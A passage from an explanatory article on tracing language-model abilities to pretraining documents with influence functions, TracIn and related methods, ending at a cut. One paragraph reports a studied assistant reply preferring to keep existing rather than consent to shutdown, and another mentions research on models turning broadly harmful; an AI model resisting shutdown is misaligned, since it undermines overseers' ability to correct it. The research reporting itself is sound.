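# Tracing language model abilities to pretraining documents, and using the results to design training data

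## What it means to trace an ability to training documents

Training data attribution estimates how much each piece of a model's training data contributed to something the model does. For large language models, it is usually used to explain a single output, such as the answer to a question, and less often to explain an ability. By training on a huge collection of ordinary text, a language model learns to do things that nobody set out to teach it, such as picking up a new task from three examples. Tracing an ability means finding the training documents that supported it, working out what they have in common, and checking that explanation by changing the data.

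This learning happens in pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model. Developers collect a corpus, mostly from the web, split it into tokens (words or fragments of words) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over the text. A token given a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and one given a probability of one in a hundred has a loss of 4.6. The model's behaviour depends on its parameters, which are millions or billions of adjustable numbers. The gradient for a text is the direction of parameter change that would raise the loss on that text fastest, and a training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

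Developers save copies of the model during training, called checkpoints. Pythia, a family of open models that much of this research relies on, has 154 checkpoints for each training run: the untrained model, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, then every thousandth step to 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*).

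A document is the unit of the corpus that receives a score. It can be a web page or a file, but researchers often cut the corpus into slices of equal length instead. *Understanding In-Context Learning via Supportive Pretraining Data* (Han, Simig and colleagues, 2023) scored slices of 2,048 tokens, and *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) used slices of 512.

### Abilities that nobody trained for

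People use "emergent" in at least two senses. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, report that academic work most commonly calls an ability emergent if small models lack it, larger models have it, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the small ones. The looser sense covers whatever develops implicitly while a model trains on next-token prediction. Tracing requires the looser sense, because an ability that grew smoothly with model size would still need explaining if nothing in the training text was there to teach it.

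In-context learning is the standard example. A prompt lists a few news headlines, each followed by a label such as "Tech" or "Politics", then one more headline with no label. The model fills in the missing label without any change to its parameters. *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023) calls the ability emergent because it arises "without specialized training data or objectives".

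Han and colleagues print such a prompt beside a text from the corpus of OPT, an open model from Meta. The text is a fan's comment on an American football game, with no labels, repeated format or task. They claim only that a typical document looks nothing like the prompts on which models show in-context learning. A corpus of 180 billion tokens very probably contains some quizzes and glossaries that come close. It is still unclear how much those few pages matter to in-context learning, and what ordinary text like the football comment contributes.

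Niu, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Illusion or Algorithm?*, tested whether models complete patterns by recalling training text or by applying a general copying rule. They built prompts from randomly drawn tokens, in which a meaningless sequence appears once, a random gap follows, and the sequence starts again. Pythia models could complete the pattern even though the exact sequence is very unlikely to occur anywhere in their training text, so they were doing more than recalling. But they did worse when the patterns consisted of rarer tokens, which we would not expect from a general copying rule. The ability therefore still depends on the statistics of the training text, and a trace can look for that dependence.

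The training text is not the only cause of an ability, though. Baherwani and colleagues compared Pythia models at five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that each started from different random parameters. The ability to repeat a sequence appeared abruptly, at a different point in each run. All ten runs acquired it at the two largest sizes, but some of the smaller models never did. A trace can identify documents that helped, but it will not by itself explain why one run acquired the ability earlier than another.

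### Supporting an answer and shaping a model

"Attribution" also refers to a quite different activity that is easy to confuse with this one. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, using the example of a model that is asked for the diameter of the moon and answers 3,475 kilometres. Corroborative attribution looks for sources that contain or support this answer. An astronomy leaflet would count even if the model never trained on it, and the same leaflet would count if a different model gave the same answer.

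Contributive attribution looks for the training documents that led the model to give this answer. It is defined by comparing the model with a second one, identical except that its training data lacked the document. Worledge and colleagues describe two ways to measure the difference. One is the change in loss on the original answer. The other is whether the answer's meaning changes. The document counts as a contributor if the second model replies "At least 3,000 kilometers", but not if it replies "3,475,000 meters", which means the same as the original answer. Researchers have almost always used the loss because its gradients can be computed directly.

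A page that corroborates a fact, such as a leaflet that states the moon's diameter, may well also be one the model learned the fact from. But an ability, such as in-context learning, is usually not a claim that a page could state or corroborate. A search for text that resembles the headline prompt would return pages about sorting news, but it wouldn't show whether the model's ability came from them.

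*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) estimates which pretraining sequences most influenced an AI assistant's reply to a request for consent to its shutdown. The assistant had said it would prefer to continue existing. For a model of 52 billion parameters, the top sequence was a science-fiction passage in which a ship's computer named Hal pleads with its crew to stay. The second followed a man close to death in a desert. Although these two ranked highest for estimated influence, neither contains the reply or supports it as a claim. For a model of 810 million parameters, the top sequences merely shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the query. These are estimates, and nobody retrained the large model without the Hal passage to see whether the reply changed.

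That missing check matters especially in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), which studies models that turn broadly harmful after narrow training. The method retrieves documents that strongly activate internal features linked to the harmful behaviour. The paper states that this does not establish that the documents caused the model to learn those features. The researchers also had to search an open substitute for the real corpus, which is not public. It is a reasonable hypothesis that such documents contributed. Filtering or adding them during training would test it, but the researchers lacked the resources to do so.

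### Three ways to change the data

Even the question "how much did this document contribute?" is ambiguous, because the answer depends on which change to the training data one imagines. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between removing a document, reweighting it, and replacing the mixture that contains it.

To illustrate the difference, suppose a corpus holds 1,000 documents, of which 100 are bilingual glossaries (cat, Katze; owl, Eule) and the rest are news stories. A model trained on this corpus can read three word pairs in a prompt and supply the second word of a fourth. Its loss on a set of such prompts is 2.00. We want to know what effect one glossary, *z*, had on this ability. Let $f(\theta)$ be the loss on those prompts when the model has parameters $\theta$.

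- **Removal.** Train again from the start without *z*. The quantity of interest is $f(\theta_{-z}) - f(\theta)$. Say the loss comes out at 2.003, a rise of 0.003. The effect is small because 99 other glossaries teach much the same thing. Two runs on identical data also differ by chance, so a real experiment would have to average over several.
- **Reweighting.** Keep *z*, but count its loss during training $1 + \varepsilon$ times instead of once, and ask how fast $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ moves away from zero: $\partial f(\theta_\varepsilon)/\partial\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$. Say one per cent of extra weight lowers the loss by 0.00001, a rate of 0.001 per full unit of weight. Influence functions estimate this rate from gradients without any retraining. With the sign set so that positive means "helps the behaviour", it is the document's influence score.
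- **Replacing part of the mixture.** Swap 100 news stories for 100 new glossaries, so that the share of glossaries goes from 10 to 20 per cent. The quantity is now $f(\theta_{w'}) - f(\theta_w)$, where $w$ and $w'$ are the old and new proportions.

None of these numbers can be calculated from the others. Removing the document means setting $\varepsilon$ to −1, so the rate of 0.001 predicts that the loss will rise by 0.001, but retraining without the document raised it by 0.003. The rate is the slope of the loss at the document's current weight, and that slope may change as the weight falls to zero. For the new mixture, a hundred glossaries at 0.001 each predict that the loss will fall to 1.90. It might fall only to 1.96, because the later glossaries repeat the earlier ones. It might even rise, if the model learned most of its German from the news stories that were removed.

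The size of the gap depends on the model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, compared the predicted effect of removing training images with the effect of actual retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. The two matched closely for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence. The estimate assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss, which is true for that classifier but not for a language model. Grosse and colleagues concede that influence functions match the effect of retraining poorly for neural networks and capture effects more local to the trained parameters. They expect the method to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits inside the model. This limits its use for tracing abilities such as in-context learning, which a model plausibly acquires by forming a new circuit.

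The effect of removing a group of documents is also hard to estimate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that removing many examples can change the parameters a lot, which makes an estimate designed for tiny changes less accurate. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) note in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that the joint effect of related examples can be much larger than the sum of their separate effects. In the invented corpus, removing any one glossary worsens the result by 0.003, so the separate effects of a hundred glossaries add up to 0.3. Removing all of them together could worsen it far more, because the model could no longer learn the same things from the remaining glossaries.

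Lee and colleagues found something close to this in a small but real model. They trained it on half web text and half synthetic arithmetic in four formats, one of which was worked examples. Blocks of worked examples were more than twice as common among the most helpful 5 per cent of blocks as in the whole corpus. They were about equally over-represented among the most harmful 5 per cent, and their average score was near zero. The format mattered despite that average. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they deleted the same number of blocks at random. Part of that drop may come from the layout, since the test problems used the same format as the worked examples.

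In the same experiment, deleting 3,200 blocks of web text from a set of 25,600 improved the score by 15 problems. It is hard to conclude that the web text was harmful, because the deletion also raised arithmetic's share of the data from 50 to 57.1 per cent.

### From outliers to pretraining corpora

According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, the idea of tracing a model's behavior to its training data grew out of robust statistics, where researchers wanted to know how far a single outlier could shift a regression line. Koh and Liang brought influence functions to neural networks in 2017. In 2022, Han and Tsvetkov introduced ORCA, which uses gradients to search a pretraining corpus for text that supports a model's performance on a task. They applied it to BERT, an early language model, on prompts without examples, and Han and colleagues adapted it to in-context learning a year later. Also in 2023, Grosse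 and colleagues reduced the computation influence functions require enough to use them on models of up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model they had been used on before had 300 million.

Recent work puts more emphasis on testing the traces. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) retrained small Pythia models with high-scoring samples deleted or repeated. Deleting the samples delayed the appearance of induction heads, components that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text, and repeating them sped it up. Doing the same to random samples had little effect. Matlin and colleagues argue that attribution should guide decisions about pretraining data, but they report no experiments. They say their position would fail if data-selection rules derived from attribution did not beat methods that use less compute on a new corpus, after counting the compute used to discover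 the rules.

Tracing has two aims, explaining an ability and designing training data, and success at the first does not guarantee success at the second. The documents that most influenced an ability are not necessarily the ones to train on next, because a document that helped form the ability may be useless to a model that already has it, as Matlin and colleagues observe. A document that had no effect early in training may also become useful later.

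A researcher first chooses the behaviour, the documents and the checkpoint to study, then scores the documents and compares the scores with the results of a plain text search. Retraining the model, or using a shorter substitute for retraining, shows whether the top-scoring documents caused the behaviour. This test should come before any attempt to work out what those documents have in common, for in-context learning and for other abilities, and to select, write or remove training text accordingly. The last step is to check whether the findings hold in a different training run.

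## Choosing the behaviour, the documents and the checkpoint

Before computing influence scores, a researcher must choose a number to measure the ability, decide what counts as a document, and pick a checkpoint. The calculation will produce a ranking even if these choices are poor, but the ranking may apply to a different question from the one the researcher had in mind.

### Turning an ability into a number

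The target measure expresses the behaviour as a number, $f(\theta)$, that depends on the model's parameters $\theta$. It has to change smoothly with the parameters because influence functions use its gradient. Accuracy does not change smoothly. Suppose a model completing "The capital of Poland is" assigns a probability of 0.30 to "Warsaw" and 0.40 to "Prague". A small parameter change that raises the probability of "Warsaw" to 0.31 leaves accuracy at zero, so the gradient of accuracy is zero and so is every document's score. The same change lowers the loss on "Warsaw" from 1.20 to 1.17. Researchers therefore trace the loss on the correct answer even when they care about accuracy.

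The simplest target measure is the loss on a whole completion:

$$f(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the completion. This measure covers everything in the completion, including its topic, tone and punctuation, so a document can score well by helping with any of them.

For in-context learning, a researcher can use the loss on the answer alone, after $k$ demonstrations: $f(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$. In the headline example, $y$ is the label of the last headline. But the loss may be low even without the demonstrations. If the model gives "Politics" a probability of 0.65 with the demonstrations and 0.60 without them, the demonstrations reduce the loss by only 0.08, from 0.51 to 0.43. Documents that teach the model about politics would then score well even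 though they have little to do with in-context learning. Subtracting the loss without demonstrations partly corrects for this.

A contrast between a right and a wrong answer isolates the ability further. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, scored each training sentence $z$ against a correct sentence $s^+$ and a minimally different wrong one $s^-$, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself", and subtracted:

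$$\Delta I(z) = I(z, s^+) - I(z, s^-)$$

Text that only makes sentences about injured boys more likely raises both scores by about the same amount, so its effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The difference should then show how much the text helps the model choose the pronoun. Subtracting the scores is the same as tracing the gap between the two losses, apart from a rescaling of the gradients. The contrast was essential for reflexives and for words such as "anymore" that need a negative, but for two other grammatical patterns and for facts, the correct sentence alone gave a similar ranking.

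Someone has to know which answer is right and write a wrong one that is otherwise the same. This is easy for grammar but hard for a long proof. Subtracting the wrong answer from the right one can also remove too much. In a plain text search, "Paris is in France" minus "Paris is in Germany" leaves only the two country names, so a page that mentions France but not Paris scores about as well as one that mentions both.

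Some behaviours have no single right answer at all. A model can flatter a user in countless ways, and the loss on one flattering reply depends heavily on its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, instead measure how strongly a text activates a concept inside the model:

$$f(\theta) = \langle v, a_\ell(x;\theta)\rangle$$

The vector $a_\ell$ holds the model's activations at layer $\ell$ for text $x$, and $v$ is a direction the researchers have already linked to the concept. In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and added remarks about identity verification and privacy. Tracing the loss led to training data about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while tracing an "evil" direction led to data about historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

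When Kowal and colleagues removed the top-ranked data and fine-tuned again, the concept-based ranking worked better than the loss-based one on all four of their synthetic datasets. On real assistant conversations, the best method was one that uses activations without gradients and needs much less compute. They tested only fine-tuning data, and a direction taken from a finished model may not be informative at an early checkpoint of pretraining.

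The target can also be a single component of the model. Chen and colleagues used a score $f_{\text{probe}}(\theta, D_{\text{probe}})$ for how well one attention head performs its function on a set of test sequences, and took gradients only over that head's parameters. This assumes the researcher knows which component is responsible for the ability. This score and the concept measure rise as the behaviour gets stronger, while a loss falls, so researchers have to flip the sign when switching between them to keep positive scores for helpful documents.

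None of these measures helps much if the model cannot do the task. If the model gives each of four options on a multiple-choice test a probability of 25 per cent, the loss is 1.39 and its gradient is not zero, so the method will still rank the documents. But text that makes the model more likely to answer B will score well on every question whose answer is B, even though that score does not reflect any ability.

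Among Sindlinger and colleagues' smaller models, the one trained on 68 million tokens preferred the grammatical sentence in pairs such as "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?" only 21.8 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The one trained on 5.6 billion tokens did so 58.7 per cent of the time. It still got only 3.6 per cent of the 7,731 facts in a standard test right, mostly because the corpus hardly covered them. Only 601 of the facts had their two names occur together at least ten times. The researchers therefore restricted the analysis to items that the full model got right and a model trained without the relevant text got wrong.

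### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

Researchers often notice an ability because accuracy on a benchmark leaps. Part of that leap can come from the scoring rule. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right independently with probability $p$, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^{10}$:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Whole answers correct |
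|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 10.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 34.9% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 59.9% |

The model improves a great deal between the first two rows, but accuracy barely moves. A much smaller improvement between the last two rows adds 25 percentage points. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the general form. If $Z_s$ is a continuous score for a model of size $s$ and $\tau$ is the pass mark, the benchmark reports $P(Z_s > \tau)$, which can rise sharply while $Z_s$ rises steadily.

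Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 about abilities that others had reported as emerging when models got larger. When they replotted the results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they acknowledged that some jumps might be real.

Later work suggests that some abilities do appear suddenly, even under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two multiple-choice benchmarks during training, using the probability of the correct answer and the Brier score, which is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the truth. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*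 (2025) scored each answer by the error on its worst token, which is as strict as exact matching but has no pass/fail cutoff. By this measure, models trained on addition still fell into two separate groups.

Berti and colleagues, however, describe a re-evaluation of thousands of models from a public leaderboard that found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This is hard to weigh against the evidence from training runs, because pooling so many models could hide jumps that happen at a different point in each.

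It helps to plot the continuous measure over the checkpoints before choosing one for tracing. If the measure was already improving long before accuracy rose, the model may have seen the documents that mattered well before the jump in accuracy.

### Pages, slices, sentences and tokens

A whole web page is the most natural unit to read, but pages vary widely in length, and a model trains on long ones in pieces. Fixed-length slices match what the model processed, but a slice can start in the middle of one page and end in the middle of another, and a useful paragraph gets the same score as everything else in the slice.

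Scoring individual sentences avoids that dilution. It suits the study of grammar, which is why Sindlinger and colleagues did it, but a sentence-level score cannot capture a pattern that repeats across a page, such as a long list of word pairs. Very short units are also a problem. In the factual part of their study, 22 per cent of the top-ranked sentences were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." The researchers attribute this to rescaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name more weight when few other words surround it.

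Researchers can measure the influence of single tokens because the loss on a text is the sum of the losses on its tokens. But a token's loss depends on the words before it, so a token is not a separate piece of data the way a page is. An experimenter can give a token's loss more weight or ignore it, but deleting the token from the text would change the loss on every token after it.

The next decision is how much of the corpus to score. A sample is enough to compare kinds of text, but it can easily miss rare documents. If ten pages in a corpus teach a particular fact, a random 2 per cent sample will miss all ten about 82 per cent of the time ($0.98^{10}$). Sindlinger and colleagues worked with five million sentences. For grammar, they kept the proportion of relevant sentences the same as in the whole corpus. For facts, they drew one general sample and added all the sentences they had identified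 as relevant to each fact. They acknowledge that the general sample may have missed text that would change the results.

Chen and colleagues took the opposite approach because they worried that a sample would omit rare but important texts. They scored every sequence, but only from the stretch of training in which the attention heads formed. Their worry was reasonable, since the top tenth of sequences accounted for up to half of the total influence. However, they could not detect any earlier text that helped the heads form.

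### When in training to look

Influence functions use gradients at one set of parameters, usually the final ones, so they treat a document's influence as fixed, regardless of when the model read it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, argue that this is wrong for networks that learn in stages, because a document can help at one stage and hurt at the next.

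Their method doesn't need the curvature of the loss. They sample many slightly different parameter settings around a checkpoint and check whether the losses on two texts, $\ell_i$ and $\ell_j$, rise and fall together. With positive scores for helpful text, the influence is the covariance $\text{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$. Suppose the model is moving from an old state U to a new state V, and the samples fall into the two with probabilities $\pi_U$ and $\pi_V$. The covariance then has an extra term on top of the average within each state:

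$$\pi_U\,\pi_V\,(\mu_{i,U} - \mu_{i,V})(\mu_{j,U} - \mu_{j,V})$$

where $\mu_{i,U}$ is the average loss on text $i$ in state U. Say the new state lowers the loss on one text from 3 to 2 and on the other from 4 to 3.5. Halfway through the transition the term is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.125. When 95 per cent of the samples are in the new state, it has shrunk to 0.024. Influence should therefore peak during transitions, and it may change sign if the two texts are related differently in the new state.

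The researchers first tested this on a tiny network that learns the features of animals and plants. The network learns to separate animals from plants, then mammals from birds, then dogs from cats. The example "dog" helped it learn "sparrow" while it was learning to separate animals from plants, but hindered it once it had to separate mammals from birds. The researchers then left "dog" out for 100 passes through the data at a time. Leaving it out hurt the learning of "cat" most around pass 3,000 and helped it most around pass 6,000.

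Similar changes occurred in Pythia-14M, a real but very small language model. Early in training, training on opening brackets improved the model's prediction of closing brackets, and vice versa, but later each made prediction of the other worse. Training on tokens that repeat an earlier pattern began to improve prediction of other such tokens at about step 128, and the effect peaked near step 30,000 before declining. Tracing only the final model would therefore understate how much such text had mattered.

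The most direct evidence comes from a model of 3 million parameters that Lee, Smith and colleagues trained for 15,000 steps. In separate runs, they quadrupled the weight of pattern-repeating tokens for 500 steps, starting at different points in training. Without this intervention, induction heads formed at around step 7,000. Starting it at step 4,000 or 5,000 made them form sooner, at about step 5,000 at the earliest. Starting it at step 2,000 had little effect, and starting it near the beginning of training delayed the heads or prevented them from forming stably. All the runs shared the same initial parameters and data order, so the difference comes from the timing. But the experiment doesn't show how far the best window would move with different initial parameters.

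Adding up influence over many checkpoints is only a partial solution, because early and late scores can cancel out. A document that scores +0.3 early and −0.3 late has a total of zero. That may be the right estimate of its overall effect, but it hides the fact that the document helped to form the ability.

Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, dispense with a target behaviour altogether. They ask how much each training step moved the model towards its own final parameters $\theta^*$. If the step changes the parameters by $\Delta_t$, its contribution is the reduction in squared distance:

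$$\|\theta^*-\theta_t\|^2 - \|\theta^*-\theta_{t+1}\|^2 = 2\Delta_t^\top(\theta^*-\theta_t) - \|\Delta_t\|^2$$

They divided this among the texts in the training step and estimated each text's share from saved checkpoints. The 18 training runs they studied covered Pythia models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including repeat runs of two of the smaller sizes.

Literary text contributed relatively more early in training, and text about science and computing contributed relatively more later. This pattern held broadly across model sizes and repeat runs. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the one examined most closely, contributions peaked at around step 40,000 of 143,000. Almost no texts pushed the model away from its final state before step 70,000, but 8 to 10 per cent did near the end.

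This is good evidence that the value of a text depends on when the model reads it, but much weaker evidence about any particular ability. When Nishida and colleagues instead measured influence on the loss for specific subjects, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently. Distance between parameters also does not directly measure difference in behaviour. Their estimate is least reliable early in training. Its correlation with the exact value was 0.62 between steps 1,000 and 2,000, compared with 0.95 after step 100,000, and they could check this only on the smallest model.

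Results can differ even between neighbouring checkpoints. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that on its own tests the gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong answers kept swinging during pretraining, although scores on ten common datasets were stable. Scoring several checkpoints around the point where the ability appears is safer than relying on one.

### Which models outsiders can trace

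Tracing an ability to pretraining documents requires the training corpus and the saved checkpoints. Tying a document to a stage of training also requires the order in which the model read the corpus. Pythia provides all three, which is why this old family of small models still dominates the research. Nishida and colleagues could sample the exact text each model read between two checkpoints.

Pythia's checkpoints are still too far apart for some purposes. Lee, Smith and colleagues found that checkpoints every 1,000 steps were too infrequent to show induction heads forming, so they trained their own Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps. Their model was trained on the data in a different order, so the results do not describe the original model exactly.

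The main alternative is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, call it the only recent, competitive open model family to release its post-training data, training frameworks and intermediate checkpoints. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, used OLMo 2 checkpoints to show that a response pattern tied to the word "thinks" arose during pretraining. They also searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 to rule out that the models had seen the test. Chen and colleagues also scored documents for OLMo 2 at 1 and 7 billion parameters, but lacked the resources to retrain models of that size to check the result.

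Most developers do not publish their pretraining corpus. Anyone who can download a model's parameters can compute the gradient of a document they have, but the parameters do not show whether the model was trained on it. Outsiders can therefore test whether a kind of text would push the model towards a behaviour, but only the developer can find the training documents that produced it.

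## Scoring documents by their gradients

Once the target measure, the documents and the checkpoint are fixed, the next step is to score each document. Removing one document at a time and retraining would take five million training runs for five million documents. Influence functions need only one gradient per document and an estimate of the training loss's curvature around the model's parameters.

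### From a small change in weight to a score

Suppose the corpus has $N$ documents and training minimises the average loss on them:

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i, \theta)$$

Assume for now that training found the exact minimum, $\theta^*$. The gradient of $J$ is zero there, because otherwise a small step could lower the loss further. Now count the loss on one document $z$ $1+\varepsilon$ times instead of once. This adds $\frac{\varepsilon}{N}L(z,\theta)$ to the objective, and the minimum moves to a new point $\theta^*(\varepsilon)$, where the gradient of the new objective is zero:

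$$\nabla J(\theta^*(\varepsilon)) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\nabla L(z, \theta^*(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating this with respect to $\varepsilon$, at $\varepsilon = 0$, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{N}\nabla L(z,\theta^*) = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d\theta^*}{d\varepsilon} = -\frac{1}{N}H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how fast the gradient changes as the parameters move. As with a weight hanging from a spring, the distance the parameters move is the force divided by the stiffness. The force comes from the document and pushes the parameters in the direction that lowers its loss. The stiffness is the curvature, which comes from the rest of the corpus.

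The target measure $f$ depends on $\varepsilon$ only through the parameters, so the chain rule multiplies this movement by the gradient of $f$. With the sign flipped so that helpful documents score positive, the influence score is

$$I(z) = \frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

The factor $1/N$ is the same for every document and does not affect the ranking, so the formulas below leave it out.

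A researcher computes $H^{-1}\nabla f$ once per query, then takes its dot product with each document's gradient. This avoids computing how the whole model would change for each document. Grosse and colleagues consider this order of calculation one of the main advantages of influence functions over retraining.

### Why curvature changes the ranking

Take a model with only two parameters. The training loss has a curvature of 10 along the first and 1 along the second, so $H = \text{diag}(10, 1)$. The query's gradient is (1, 1), so its loss is equally sensitive to both parameters. Document A has the gradient (5, 0) and document B has (0, 1).

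The plain dot product with the query's gradient is 5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. Dividing by the curvature reverses the order, because A's large gradient is on a parameter that the rest of the corpus strongly constrains. A then scores 5/10 = 0.5 and B scores 1/1 = 1. Cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, gives both documents 0.71.

A further document, C, has the gradient (12, 0). This points in the same direction as A's gradient but is larger, perhaps because C is longer or because the model predicts it badly. The last column of the table corrects for both curvature and gradient size by multiplying every gradient by $H^{-1/2}$ and then taking the cosine.

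| Document | Gradient | Dot product | With curvature | Cosine | Curvature and cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (5, 0) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| C | (12, 0) | 12 | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.30 |

Documents with large gradients tend to rank high for every query. Correcting for curvature reduces this advantage in directions where the whole corpus constrains the model. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the correction as favouring influence specific to the concept under study over directions that disturb the model broadly. Some of the advantage remains after the correction, since C still ranks above B. Normalising the gradients, which scales them all to the same length, removes it completely.

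Normalising also changes what the score means. If the assumptions hold, giving C one per cent more weight would lower the query's loss more than giving B one per cent more, but normalising removes this information. According to Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, a normalised ranking finds the documents that change the query's loss most for a given change in the overall loss. This is often more useful to someone reading the list, because the same few outliers no longer appear under every query. However, it also introduces the bias towards very short fragments that Sindlinger and colleagues found.

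### When training has not reached a minimum

Language models don't meet the derivation's assumption that the model is at the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss. Developers stop training while the loss is still falling. In large networks, the loss is also flat in some directions, where dividing by the curvature means dividing by zero, and curves downwards in others, where the division reverses the sign of the contribution.

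Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix $G$. This treats the model's outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters, and it never has negative curvature. They also add a constant $\lambda$, called damping, to the curvature in every direction:

$$I(z) = \nabla f^\top (G + \lambda \mathbf{I})^{-1}\nabla L(z)$$

Here $\mathbf{I}$ is the identity matrix. The ranking can depend on the choice of damping. In the two-parameter example, A scores $5/(10+\lambda)$ and B scores $1/(1+\lambda)$, so A ranks above B again when $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25. If $\lambda$ is much larger than every curvature, the ranking is the same as for the plain dot product.

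Bae, Ng and colleagues investigated why influence functions give different results from retraining in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022). They used tasks ranging from regression to language modelling and split the discrepancy into five parts. Two are calculation errors, one from approximating a curve by its slope and the other from inverting the matrix inexactly. In most networks, these two were at least ten times smaller than the rest.

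The other three arise because the formula describes a different experiment from retraining. It starts from the finished model instead of random parameters. Its damping keeps the new parameters close to the old ones, which retraining doesn't do. And if the original training stopped early, further training changes the model regardless of which document is removed.

Bae and colleagues identified the quantity that the formula does estimate and named it the proximal Bregman response function. It is the effect of $\varepsilon$ on the parameters that minimise

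$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D_i(\theta, \theta^s) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N} L(z,\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta-\theta^s\|^2$$

where $\theta^s$ are the parameters at which training stopped. The term $D_i$, a Bregman divergence, measures how far the predictions on document $i$ have moved from those of the finished model. For a language model it is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The formula therefore estimates what would happen if the finished model learned slightly more from $z$ while its other predictions and its parameters changed as little as possible.

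This helps explain why the method can miss how an ability first formed. If a model already predicts a document almost perfectly, the document's gradient and score are both close to zero, however much the document mattered when the model first read it. Grosse and colleagues tested whether their calculation matches the proximal Bregman response, but not how well that response captures what happens during training.

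### Leaving the curvature out

The cheapest method treats the curvature as equal in all directions. Gradient similarity is the dot product

$$I(z) = \nabla f(\theta)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

or the corresponding cosine. It needs one gradient per document and no matrix at all, but it makes the mistake that put document A first.

TracIn, which Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, introduced, arrives at a similar formula by another route. Suppose that at step $t$ the model trains on $z$ with learning rate $\eta_t$, the number that sets the size of the step. The parameters move by $-\eta_t\nabla L(z,\theta_t)$, and the query's loss falls by approximately

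$$f(\theta_t) - f(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\, \nabla f(\theta_t)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_t)$$

Ideally, TracIn would add up these reductions over every step that used $z$. Pruthi and colleagues made this practical by using saved checkpoints $c$ instead:

$$I(z) = \sum_c \eta_c\, \nabla f(\theta_c)^\top \nabla L(z,\theta_c)$$

TracIn does not require the model to be at a minimum of the loss, and it covers more of training than a single checkpoint does. Computation grows with the number of checkpoints, so ten checkpoints need ten gradients per document. The formula leaves out everything that happens after each step. If a document lowers the query's loss at step 1,000 and the next hundred steps undo the change, TracIn still counts the full reduction. A language model also typically trains on a document only once or a few times, so most of the terms in the sum describe moments when it was training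 on something else.

### Compressing the gradients

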